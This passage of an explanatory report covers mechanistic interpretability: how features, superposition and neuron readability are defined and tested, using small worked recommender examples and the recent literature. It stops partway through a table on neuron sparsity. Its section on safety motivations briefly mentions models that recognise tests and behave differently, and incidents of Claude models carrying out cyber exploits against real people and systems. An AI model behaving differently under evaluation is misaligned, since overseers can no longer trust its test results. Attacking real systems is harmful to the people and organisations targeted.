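# Reading the features inside neural networks, and whether it can be done for production recommender systems

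## What is inside a trained model and what reading it would mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program made mostly of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces another list, which engineers treat as a prediction. Neural networks write text, recognise images, and choose the posts, products and films that people see in feeds, shops and streaming services. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies the arithmetic itself. Its researchers search the intermediate results for quantities that stand for something a person can name, such as a curve in an image or the genre of a film, and call these quantities features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a comparison by Chris Olah, one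 of the field's founders, between this work and reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The instructions of a compiled program can all be inspected, but the programmers' names for its variables are usually gone.

### Weights, layers and activations

Most of a network's numbers are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another. They usually start random. A training procedure then runs an example through the network, compares the prediction with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. The quantity that training reduces (or increases) is called the training objective. Engineers choose the objective, the data and the general layout, but nobody writes the weights by hand or decides what any one of them is for. This is why Anthropic's chief executive,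 Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people who look inside such a system see "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

A network computes in stages called layers. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input, so it changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each unit in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, is a neuron, and its activation is a single number.

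A small film recommender with invented weights shows the whole process. The model holds an embedding for every user and every film: a short list of numbers, set in training like the weights, by which the model represents that user or film. Here the embeddings have two numbers each. One user has 0.8 and −0.5, and one film has 1.2 and 0.4. These four numbers go into a hidden layer of three neurons, A, B and C. Each neuron multiplies the four inputs by four weights of its own, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

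activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

| Neuron | Weights on the user's numbers (0.8, −0.5) | Weights on the film's numbers (1.2, 0.4) | Bias | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.2 | 1.5, −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| B | −1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.5, −1.0 | −0.5, 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For neuron A the sum is 0.8 − 0.1 + 1.8 − 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.3, so the layer's activation is the list (1.3, 0, 0.6). The output layer has one unit, with weights of 1.0, −0.8 and −0.5 on A, B and C, so its total is 1.3 − 0 − 0.3 = 1.0. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns a total s into a probability. Here it gives 0.73, the network's predicted probability that this user will finish this film.

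Anyone who has the weights can print every intermediate number in this calculation, change one of them and run the rest again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with the difficulty of observing a living brain. But the numbers have no labels, and the file that stores the model doesn't show what a value of 1.3 for neuron A means, or whether it means anything. The same is true of full-size models. The neurons in the image network studied in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) perform the same step as A, B and C, a weighted sum with negative totals set to zero. Language models add other operations, but their activations are also "lists of raw numbers" that a human reader cannot interpret unaided, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni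 and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

Language models and recommenders both look up embeddings, pass them through layers of weights, and turn the last activation into a prediction. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word, while a recommender predicts a user's response to an item. Researchers already know what words mean, so the words that strongly activate a neuron give them some clue to what it represents. But a user or film may enter a recommender as only an identifier, with an embedding learned from records of who watched what. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that a language model passes one evolving representation forward, whereas the recommenders it studies keep separate embeddings for users and items and derive relevance from the match between them. A method that describes film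 embeddings faithfully may still lose the information that determines which film suits which user.

### Four claims about one quantity

Suppose the film above is a horror film. A researcher runs many more films through the small network for the same user and finds that neuron A's activation is high for horror films and zero for nearly all others. Saying that the researcher has found the horror feature and partly explained the recommender would combine four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

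The weakest claim is that the quantity tracks something nameable. A researcher can support it by observation alone, listing the inputs that give high values and checking what they have in common. Arviv and colleagues did this on a small scale, with two recommenders trained on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They used a learned dictionary to split the embeddings into 22 candidate quantities. In one recommender, the 50 films with the highest values on one quantity were all horror films, according to the genre tags in the data. In the other recommender, the figure was 96%. This is good evidence of tracking, but it covers only the films with the highest values. A quantity could pass the same test and still be near zero for half the horror films in the catalogue. The name can also be slightly wrong. In the small network, if the user's numbers are −0.8 and 0.1, neuron A's total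 for the same horror film is −0.18, so its activation is zero. "Horror film shown to a certain kind of viewer" would therefore be a better label than "horror film".

Tracking does not establish that the model uses the quantity, so the researcher has to intervene to find out. Setting neuron A to zero while leaving everything else alone lowers the output total from 1.0 to −0.3 and the prediction from 73% to 43%, so the network does rely on A for this input. If the output unit's weight on A were 0 instead of 1.0, neuron A would be just as high for horror films and every observational test would give the same result, but setting A to zero would change nothing. Under this report's definition, which is not the only one, a quantity is a feature only if it passes both tests, and it remains a candidate until it passes the second.

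Arviv and colleagues report that they could suppress horror for sensitive users by adjusting the horror quantity, which shows that the recommender's scores respond to it. Barez and colleagues regard a successful intervention of this kind as much weaker evidence than an identified mechanism, and they ask for three measurements. Necessity is how much of a behaviour disappears when the researcher removes a component, sufficiency is how much survives when only that component is left running, and specificity is how far the effects stay confined to that behaviour. If adjusting the horror quantity also lowered the scores of every foreign-language film, its specificity would be low even if it suppressed horror successfully.

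A third claim is that the quantities found so far account for most of the computation. This can be false even when the first two claims are true. For the original user, a comedy with the embedding (−0.6, 0.9) leaves A and B at zero and sets C to 2.5, so the output total is −1.25 and the prediction is 22%. A researcher who has read only neuron A can explain much of the prediction for the horror film but none of the prediction for the comedy.

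Barez and colleagues give a formula, loss recovery, that puts a number on this. Say the user in fact finished the horror film and abandoned the comedy. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Averaged over the two films, the error is 0.283 for the full network. It rises to 0.467 when only neuron A stays on, and to 0.693 when the whole hidden layer is off and every prediction is 50%. Loss recovery is the share of the gap that the understood part closes:

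(0.693 − 0.467) / (0.693 − 0.283) = 0.55

On these two films, neuron A accounts for a little over half of what the hidden layer contributes. The figure depends on the films chosen and on the baseline; replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros would change it. How neatly the neuron can be labelled does not affect the figure. Arviv and colleagues had to add a term to their training method so that the rebuilt embeddings would reproduce the recommender's own predictions. Without that term, the rebuilt top-30 lists matched the originals poorly.

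The quantities inside a network are not enough to show what the system is set up to achieve, which is what matters most to people outside the field. In the small network, the 73% was described above as the chance that the user will finish the film, but the arithmetic would be identical if it were the chance of a click. The meaning of the output comes from the training data and the objective, and the eighteen weights and biases record neither. The same is true of Arviv and colleagues' recommenders. The researchers counted every film a user had rated as a positive example, including films the user had rated badly. The models therefore learned to predict something closer to "would watch and rate" than "would enjoy", but a model could have a perfectly clean horror quantity in either case. In a commercial service, a formula outside the network usually combines several predictions into the score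 that orders the feed, and even a complete account of the network would leave that formula out.

Features may still be useful as evidence about aims. A model trained on clicks and a model trained on enjoyment might well rely on different quantities, and a researcher might be able to tell them apart. But inferring a model's aim from those quantities needs its own test.

### How the field developed

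The idea that a network's internal units might stand for something goes back, according to Barez and colleagues, to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others on how a network can spread a concept over several units. Modern research began with image-recognition networks. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed ways to visualise what the units in these networks respond to, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the later ones. Others soon found individual neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. In 2020 Olah and colleagues built a research programme on such findings, based on three claims they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into "circuits" that a person can follow, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. Their examples included neurons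 for curves and for dog heads, and a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. They also reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to Amodei, such mixed neurons turned out to be very common in language models and blocked progress for a time.

From 2023 several groups got round the obstacle by training a second network to split activations into a learned dictionary of cleaner quantities. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the third claim above was far from established. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities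 update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. Some researchers now train models to translate activations into sentences. Others have gone back to studying neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field, including Cammarata himself, misread the early evidence that networks tangle concepts together.

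### Why people want such readings

The most common reason to read a model's features is debugging. When a model makes a strange prediction, its developers want to find the quantity responsible and correct it. Tracking and use are often enough for that, even if the rest of the network stays obscure.

Safety researchers want more than tests of behaviour, which cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give the same answers through very different internal computations, one of them fragile. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Lindsey describes growing demand for investigations into what drove a model's decisions in real incidents, such as Claude models carrying out cyber exploits against real people and systems. Finding one suspicious quantity may be enough to explain an incident, but ruling out a dangerous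 tendency is much harder because it requires knowing that the quantities found cover most of the computation. Barez and colleagues add that the field's working assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

Accountability is the reason that applies most directly to recommenders. The law already requires explanations in some areas, and Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where this requirement rules out opaque models. Arviv and colleagues argue that opaque embeddings weaken users' trust and raise concerns about fairness, at a time when recommenders influence what information and culture people come across. A user who asks why horror films keep appearing might be satisfied to learn that the model contains a quantity for horror that raises those films' scores. A regulator is more likely to ask what the service is trying to maximise, and the answer depends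 on the training objective and the formula that orders the feed, as well as on anything inside the network.

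## What counts as a feature

In the film recommender above, the candidate for a horror feature was a single neuron. Few researchers expect features in general to correspond to single neurons, and they disagree about how else to define them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, could not find a definition they were confident about. Their working definition was a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron, and they warned against settling on a definition too early. The definition a researcher chooses determines what they look for and how much evidence they need before reporting a feature.

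### Five definitions

Two current definitions treat a feature as a dictionary element or as a circuit. A dictionary element comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the original network's activations from a few active units called latents. A circuit is a part of the original network's computation that produces some behaviour, and is drawn as nodes with information flowing between them.

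| Definition | A feature is | Its strength on one input | Must the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one unit of a hidden layer | the neuron's activation | no |
| Direction | a fixed vector in activation space | how far the activation points along the vector | no |
| Dictionary element | one vector from the set that a sparse autoencoder has learned | the activation of the matching latent | no |
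| Circuit node | a component or smaller unit in the circuit behind a behaviour | depends on the node | yes |
| Geometric structure | a direction, curve or other shape that predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it | depends on the shape | yes |

The neuron definition depends on individual neurons being special. They are special in the film network's hidden layer, because the step that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each neuron separately. The individual numbers in an embedding are not. An engineer could rotate all the film embeddings by the same angle and adjust the weights that read them, which would change the numbers but leave every prediction the same, so there is no reason to expect the second number of a film's embedding to stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something in the design makes the individual numbers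 special. Even in those layers, mixed neurons like the one for cats and cars are common, and researchers still dispute how far that rules out the neuron definition.

A circuit node has a guaranteed link to behaviour, but the definition is otherwise loose. Barez and colleagues allow a node to be a whole block of the network, which may do many jobs at once. They also allow it to be a feature, which must then be defined separately.

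Their own definition is geometric. A feature is a structure in activation space, of any shape, whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) drops the concept from the definition. It defines a feature as any subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin, and leaves the feature's meaning to be determined by experiment. This keeps interpretation out of the definition, but it also gives every layer with more than one neuron infinitely many features, nearly all of them of no interest.

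### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a study of how networks lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, write it for one layer as a sum:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Here x is the input and a(x) is the layer's activation. Each φ is a feature vector that stays the same for every input, and each f(x) is a single number measuring how strongly that feature is present in x. Researchers usually add that the sum is sparse, meaning that most of the strengths are zero on any one input.

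Take a layer with two neurons in which horror has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and subtitles have the vector (−0.6, 0.8). A film with horror at strength 2 and subtitles at strength 1 produces this activation:

2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.0, 2.0)

Neither neuron isolates horror, but multiplying the activation by the horror vector, number by number, and adding the results gives its strength: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.0. This reading is exact because the two feature vectors are at right angles. Suppose the layer also stores "long film" along (1, 0). If a longer cut of the same film has that feature at strength 1, its activation is (2.0, 2.0), and the horror reading rises to 2.8 even though the strength of horror is still 2.0. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions, which causes this kind of interference.

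The formula requires only the final step, from features to activation, to be linear, as Elhage and colleagues stress. The features themselves can be complex functions of the input. Recognising a horror film, for example, may take many non-linear steps.

It is harder to say what would make the hypothesis false, because the formula alone excludes almost nothing. Any pair of numbers, for example, is a sum of multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The substantive claim is that the sum needs only a few fixed vectors, each standing for one concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims that the hypothesis has historically combined: every concept lies along a single line, and the model's state is a sparse sum of such concepts. A concept that needs two dimensions together would refute the first claim. The second would fail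 if concepts did not simply add, for instance if horror pointed one way in subtitled films and another way in dubbed ones. A defender could reply that "subtitled horror" and "dubbed horror" are two features, each with its own direction, so a test is convincing only if the researcher has fixed the list of concepts beforehand.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the claim, that linear features are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version, that some concepts have linear features. One solid counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. The weak version has considerable support, because simple classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single direction to the activations often changes behaviour as expected.

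### The pattern and what it stands for

Part of the disagreement over definitions is about words. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for two things, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the pattern inside the network, such as neuron A in the film recommender. The content is what the vehicle stands for, such as "horror film".

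Masip and colleagues use "feature" for the content, a pattern in the data that a vector encodes. Barez and colleagues use it for the vehicle, which encodes that content. "Features are linear" is a reasonable hypothesis about vehicles, but it is usually false of contents, which Masip and colleagues describe as often highly non-linear patterns in the input. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) distinguishes the two formally. It treats a feature as content and defines it as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. For hue, the set is the colour wheel, and for years of the twentieth century, it is a line from 1900 to 1999. The claim that the activations form a matching shape is then a testable hypothesis.

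Embeddings of colour names from an OpenAI model fall roughly on a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and GPT-2's activations for years lie along a curve in almost perfect date order (rank correlation above 0.99). But a matching order doesn't show that every point on the curve represents something, and researchers drew that conclusion too soon about days of the week.

### Days of the week on a circle

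Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. They also gave an exact test for whether such a pattern is a single feature. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they vary independently, and dog breeds are reducible because an animal has only one breed. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other. Real data meet this definition only to varying degrees, so they scored 1,000 clusters of dictionary elements from GPT-2 for irreducibility. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

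The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every concept lies along a line, but a representation can still be written as a sum of features. In the version that Modell and colleagues use, each feature has a subspace instead of a fixed vector. One number gives how strongly a weekday is present, and the direction of a vector within the subspace gives which day it is. The original formula is the special case in which that direction is fixed.

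Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously around the circle. The circle's shape suggested this interpretation, since the points between Monday and Tuesday ought to stand for times between them.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that inference in Llama-3.1-8B. They reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. A push of the same size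 along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction outside the circle, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

The angle weakly predicts the time of day, but the model didn't use it to tell the time in any of the twelve sentence openings tested. The angle would count as a time-of-day feature under a definition that requires only prediction, but not under the geometric definition. The ring is better described as seven separate states through which researchers had drawn a curve. This may not carry over to concepts that are continuous, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to later work.

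Whether a model uses the circle depends on the task. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and moved the activation to another day's place on the circle. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition instead of turning around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February.

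Their best evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from a months question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. The circle was visible at the word "August", but not at the position and layer where the addition took place. These results fit the earlier ones if the circle carries the starting day or month into the calculation but plays no part in the adding. GPT-2 has the circle too, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, when guessing would get about 7, so a finding that a model "uses" a pattern needs to specify the task.

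### Counting characters along a curve

The definitions can disagree about the same activations. One example is how a language model represents the number of characters in a line of text. Much text in training data has a fixed line width, so a model needs this count to predict line breaks well. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. After the first layer, a linear formula recovers it from the activation with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Someone who defines features as directions might end the analysis there.

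But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions hold 95% of the curve's variation. A learned dictionary covers the curve with ten elements, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The count is therefore one direction, ten dictionary elements or one curve, depending on the definition of a feature. The model does use these six dimensions. When the researchers replaced the average activation for one count with that for another in only those dimensions, the model changed its decision about where to break the line of text.

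Later layers read activations mainly through weighted sums, which plausibly explains the curve. If the count lay on a straight line, a weighted sum could return only the count itself, rescaled or shifted. Modell and colleagues show that bending the line through more dimensions lets weighted sums compute many other functions of the count. Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would also allow this but would use more dimensions than necessary.

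*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a dictionary can capture a curve. A small group of elements can span the whole curve, or many elements can each cover one stretch of it, as with the character count. No single element corresponds to the whole concept in either case, so somebody has to work out which elements belong together.

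Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should choose among decompositions by purpose rather than expect one true decomposition. That seems right for the character count. The ten elements helped Gurnee and colleagues find the mechanism, and the curve made it easier to follow how the model compares the count with the line width. Choosing by purpose doesn't make every description acceptable, though. Describing the weekdays as a continuous ring led to a wrong prediction about the model's behaviour.

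### Patterns without a name

The opposite case is a pattern that the model uses but nobody can name. Barez and colleagues say that a concept need not have a natural human description. But they introduce features by tying them to "human-interpretable" concepts, so it is unclear whether a pattern nobody can name would count as a feature.

Llama's arithmetic is a mild example. The 28 neurons that do most of the adding track where the sum falls in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. People studying how a model handles months would probably not have looked for a fourteenth month. Feucht and colleagues recognised the pattern because earlier research on addition had described it. Even so, they had to amplify these quantities tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that the description is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar difficulty. Their first attempts made little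 progress because they were searching for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

Both teams could put what they found into words. Joshi and colleagues think some structures may require new words, and warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto unfamiliar patterns. They also cite work in which concepts drawn from a model improved chess grandmasters' play, which suggests that people can develop the vocabulary they lack. Recommenders are likely to contain patterns that have no name yet, since regularities in who watched what need not match any genre label.

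### The working definition

Later sections keep the definition used for the film recommender, in which a feature is a quantity inside the model that tracks something nameable and that the model uses. "Feature" refers to the quantity, and the feature's name describes what it tracks. This definition is close to that of Barez and colleagues, but it also requires a name. The quantity is usually a single number, the distance along a direction, but it can also be a position on a circle or curve, which takes several numbers to record.

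The definition leaves out patterns that a model uses but nobody has managed to describe, so a complete list of features in this sense could still miss much of the computation in a language model or a recommender. It also leaves out the steps by which a model computes one feature from others. For example, knowing that Llama has a feature for "August" does not explain how the model gets from August to February.

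## Whether single neurons can be read

Neurons are the most convenient candidates for features because a researcher can examine them without first training a second model to find directions. For several years most researchers didn't try to read them, because they had concluded that a typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

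### The superposition argument

The argument against reading neurons has four steps:

1. The data contain more nameable things than the network has neurons.
2. Each of these things is absent from most inputs, so any two of them seldom occur together.
3. A network can therefore let unrelated things share neurons at little cost, because they rarely get in each other's way.
4. A shared neuron responds to a mixture with no common theme, so nobody can read it on its own.

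This kind of sharing is called superposition. The first two steps describe the data and are plausible for language, since the training text mentions a vast number of people, places and phrases, and most sentences mention very few of them. The other two are easier to question. Training might reduce the number of neurons needed in another way, for example by giving each neuron a broader subject. And if the things that share a neuron are related, a researcher can still read the neuron as representing something more general.

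A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, warns against treating the two as the same. In the earlier example of horror and subtitles, both neurons responded to both features because the features didn't line up with the neurons. The layer had two neurons, enough to represent both features without superposition.

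### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a film recommender has a layer with two dimensions and needs three features that rarely occur in the same film: horror, opera and boxing. It can give each one a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

horror = (1, 0), opera = (−0.5, 0.87), boxing = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads each feature with the same multiply-and-add step as in the horror and subtitles example. Applying that step to two of the directions gives their dot product, which measures how much one feature disturbs the reading of the other. The dot product is −0.5 for every pair of directions here. A threshold then replaces negative readings with zero, as in the hidden layer of the small film network.

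| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings for horror, opera, boxing | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| horror | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| horror and opera | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the threshold removes all the interference and the reading is exact. With two, each feature reads at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and every feature reads as zero.

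Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. The layer could instead give horror and opera a dimension each and always guess the average value for boxing. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error, added up over the three features, is then:

sharing: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

dropping boxing: p(1 − p)

If each feature appears in one film in 20, the error is about 0.004 with sharing and 0.048 without it, twelve times as much. The two errors are equal when each feature appears in one film in three. If features are more common than that, dropping the boxing feature gives a smaller error than sharing.

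Sharing dimensions makes the individual numbers harder to read. If the two dimensions are neurons, the first responds to opera, boxing and horror, while the second has a value of 0.87 for opera, −0.87 for boxing and 0 for horror.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements by itself. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was usually zero, and trained small networks to squeeze the inputs into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them:

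rebuilt input = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, W holds one direction per feature, and b is a list of constants. The networks were trained to reduce the squared error, with errors on more important features counting more.

With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the threshold always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the threshold did the same when features were common. As the researchers made features rarer, it stored more of them, starting with the less important ones. It arranged them first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more complex shapes. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. The change from dropping a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt.

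Rotating the dimensions in those networks would not have changed the network's output, so they were not neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with ten features, five neurons and a threshold in the hidden layer. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

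These experiments show that the third step of the argument can follow from the first two. But the researchers built the first two into the data by choosing many rare features and few dimensions. They wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known evidence from real networks was the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. According to AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons*, the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons.

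The figures for language models looked worse. Cammarata recalls two from 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, an automated project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition offered an explanation, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

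### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. They thought the network was storing the car across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But he writes that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same shape.

He also revisited InceptionV1's last layer, where the early researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. He retrained the network with the same size and training data but with later improvements to its architecture, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. This counts strongly against superposition as the reason the original neurons were hard to interpret, because the retrained network had as many things to represent and no more room for them.

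Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader subjects, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The superposition argument suggests that the smaller versions should instead mix more unrelated things.

The neurons in a language model sit in blocks called MLPs. Each block reads the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model carries forward for each token (a word or piece of a word), and adds to it. In current models a neuron's activation can be negative or positive, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

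He explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that started with one subject and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects were unrelated.

The essay presents a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages. The models, the tools and the criterion all changed between the two estimates, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner networks have become.

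### Predicting and simulating neurons

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has groups of neurons called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of these groups. To test how many neurons matter at a time, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

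This makes neurons more practical to study, because a researcher can ignore most of them on any given token. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. But the neurons in a sparse set could still be unreadable, so Tigges and colleagues also examined what individual neurons do.

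The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own computational function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

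AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues gave the descriptions to another model and tested them in several ways:

- **Detection.** The model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text.
- **Simulation.** The model guessed the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switched the real neuron off, put the guesses in its place and measured how far the predictions recovered. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
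- **Synthesis.** The model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is a fairly easy test. A description as vague as "places in the American West" might pass it for the Colorado neuron, since few random passages are about the American West. Simulation is harder because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and any activation it misses leaves some damage unrepaired. A rare second function could still go undetected by all of these tests. The evidence is strongest for strong activations, which the model depended on most and the descriptions predicted best.

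### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that fires on several topics may do the same thing each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examined what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. Their design relies on the fact, stated in their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), that an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation on each token. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers.

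One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An earlier automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept. It also doesn't rule out that later layers use the same vector differently in different contexts.

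They also revisited the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This matters for the superposition argument because a network can represent many things by combining a few readable neurons, so having more nameable things than neurons doesn't by itself force it into superposition. For example, with ten neurons for genres, ten for decades and ten for countries, a recommender could distinguish 1,000 kinds of film, even though each neuron would represent only one genre, decade or country.

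### How many neurons a prediction needs

The sparsity figure in Tigges and colleagues' paper comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token.

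| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

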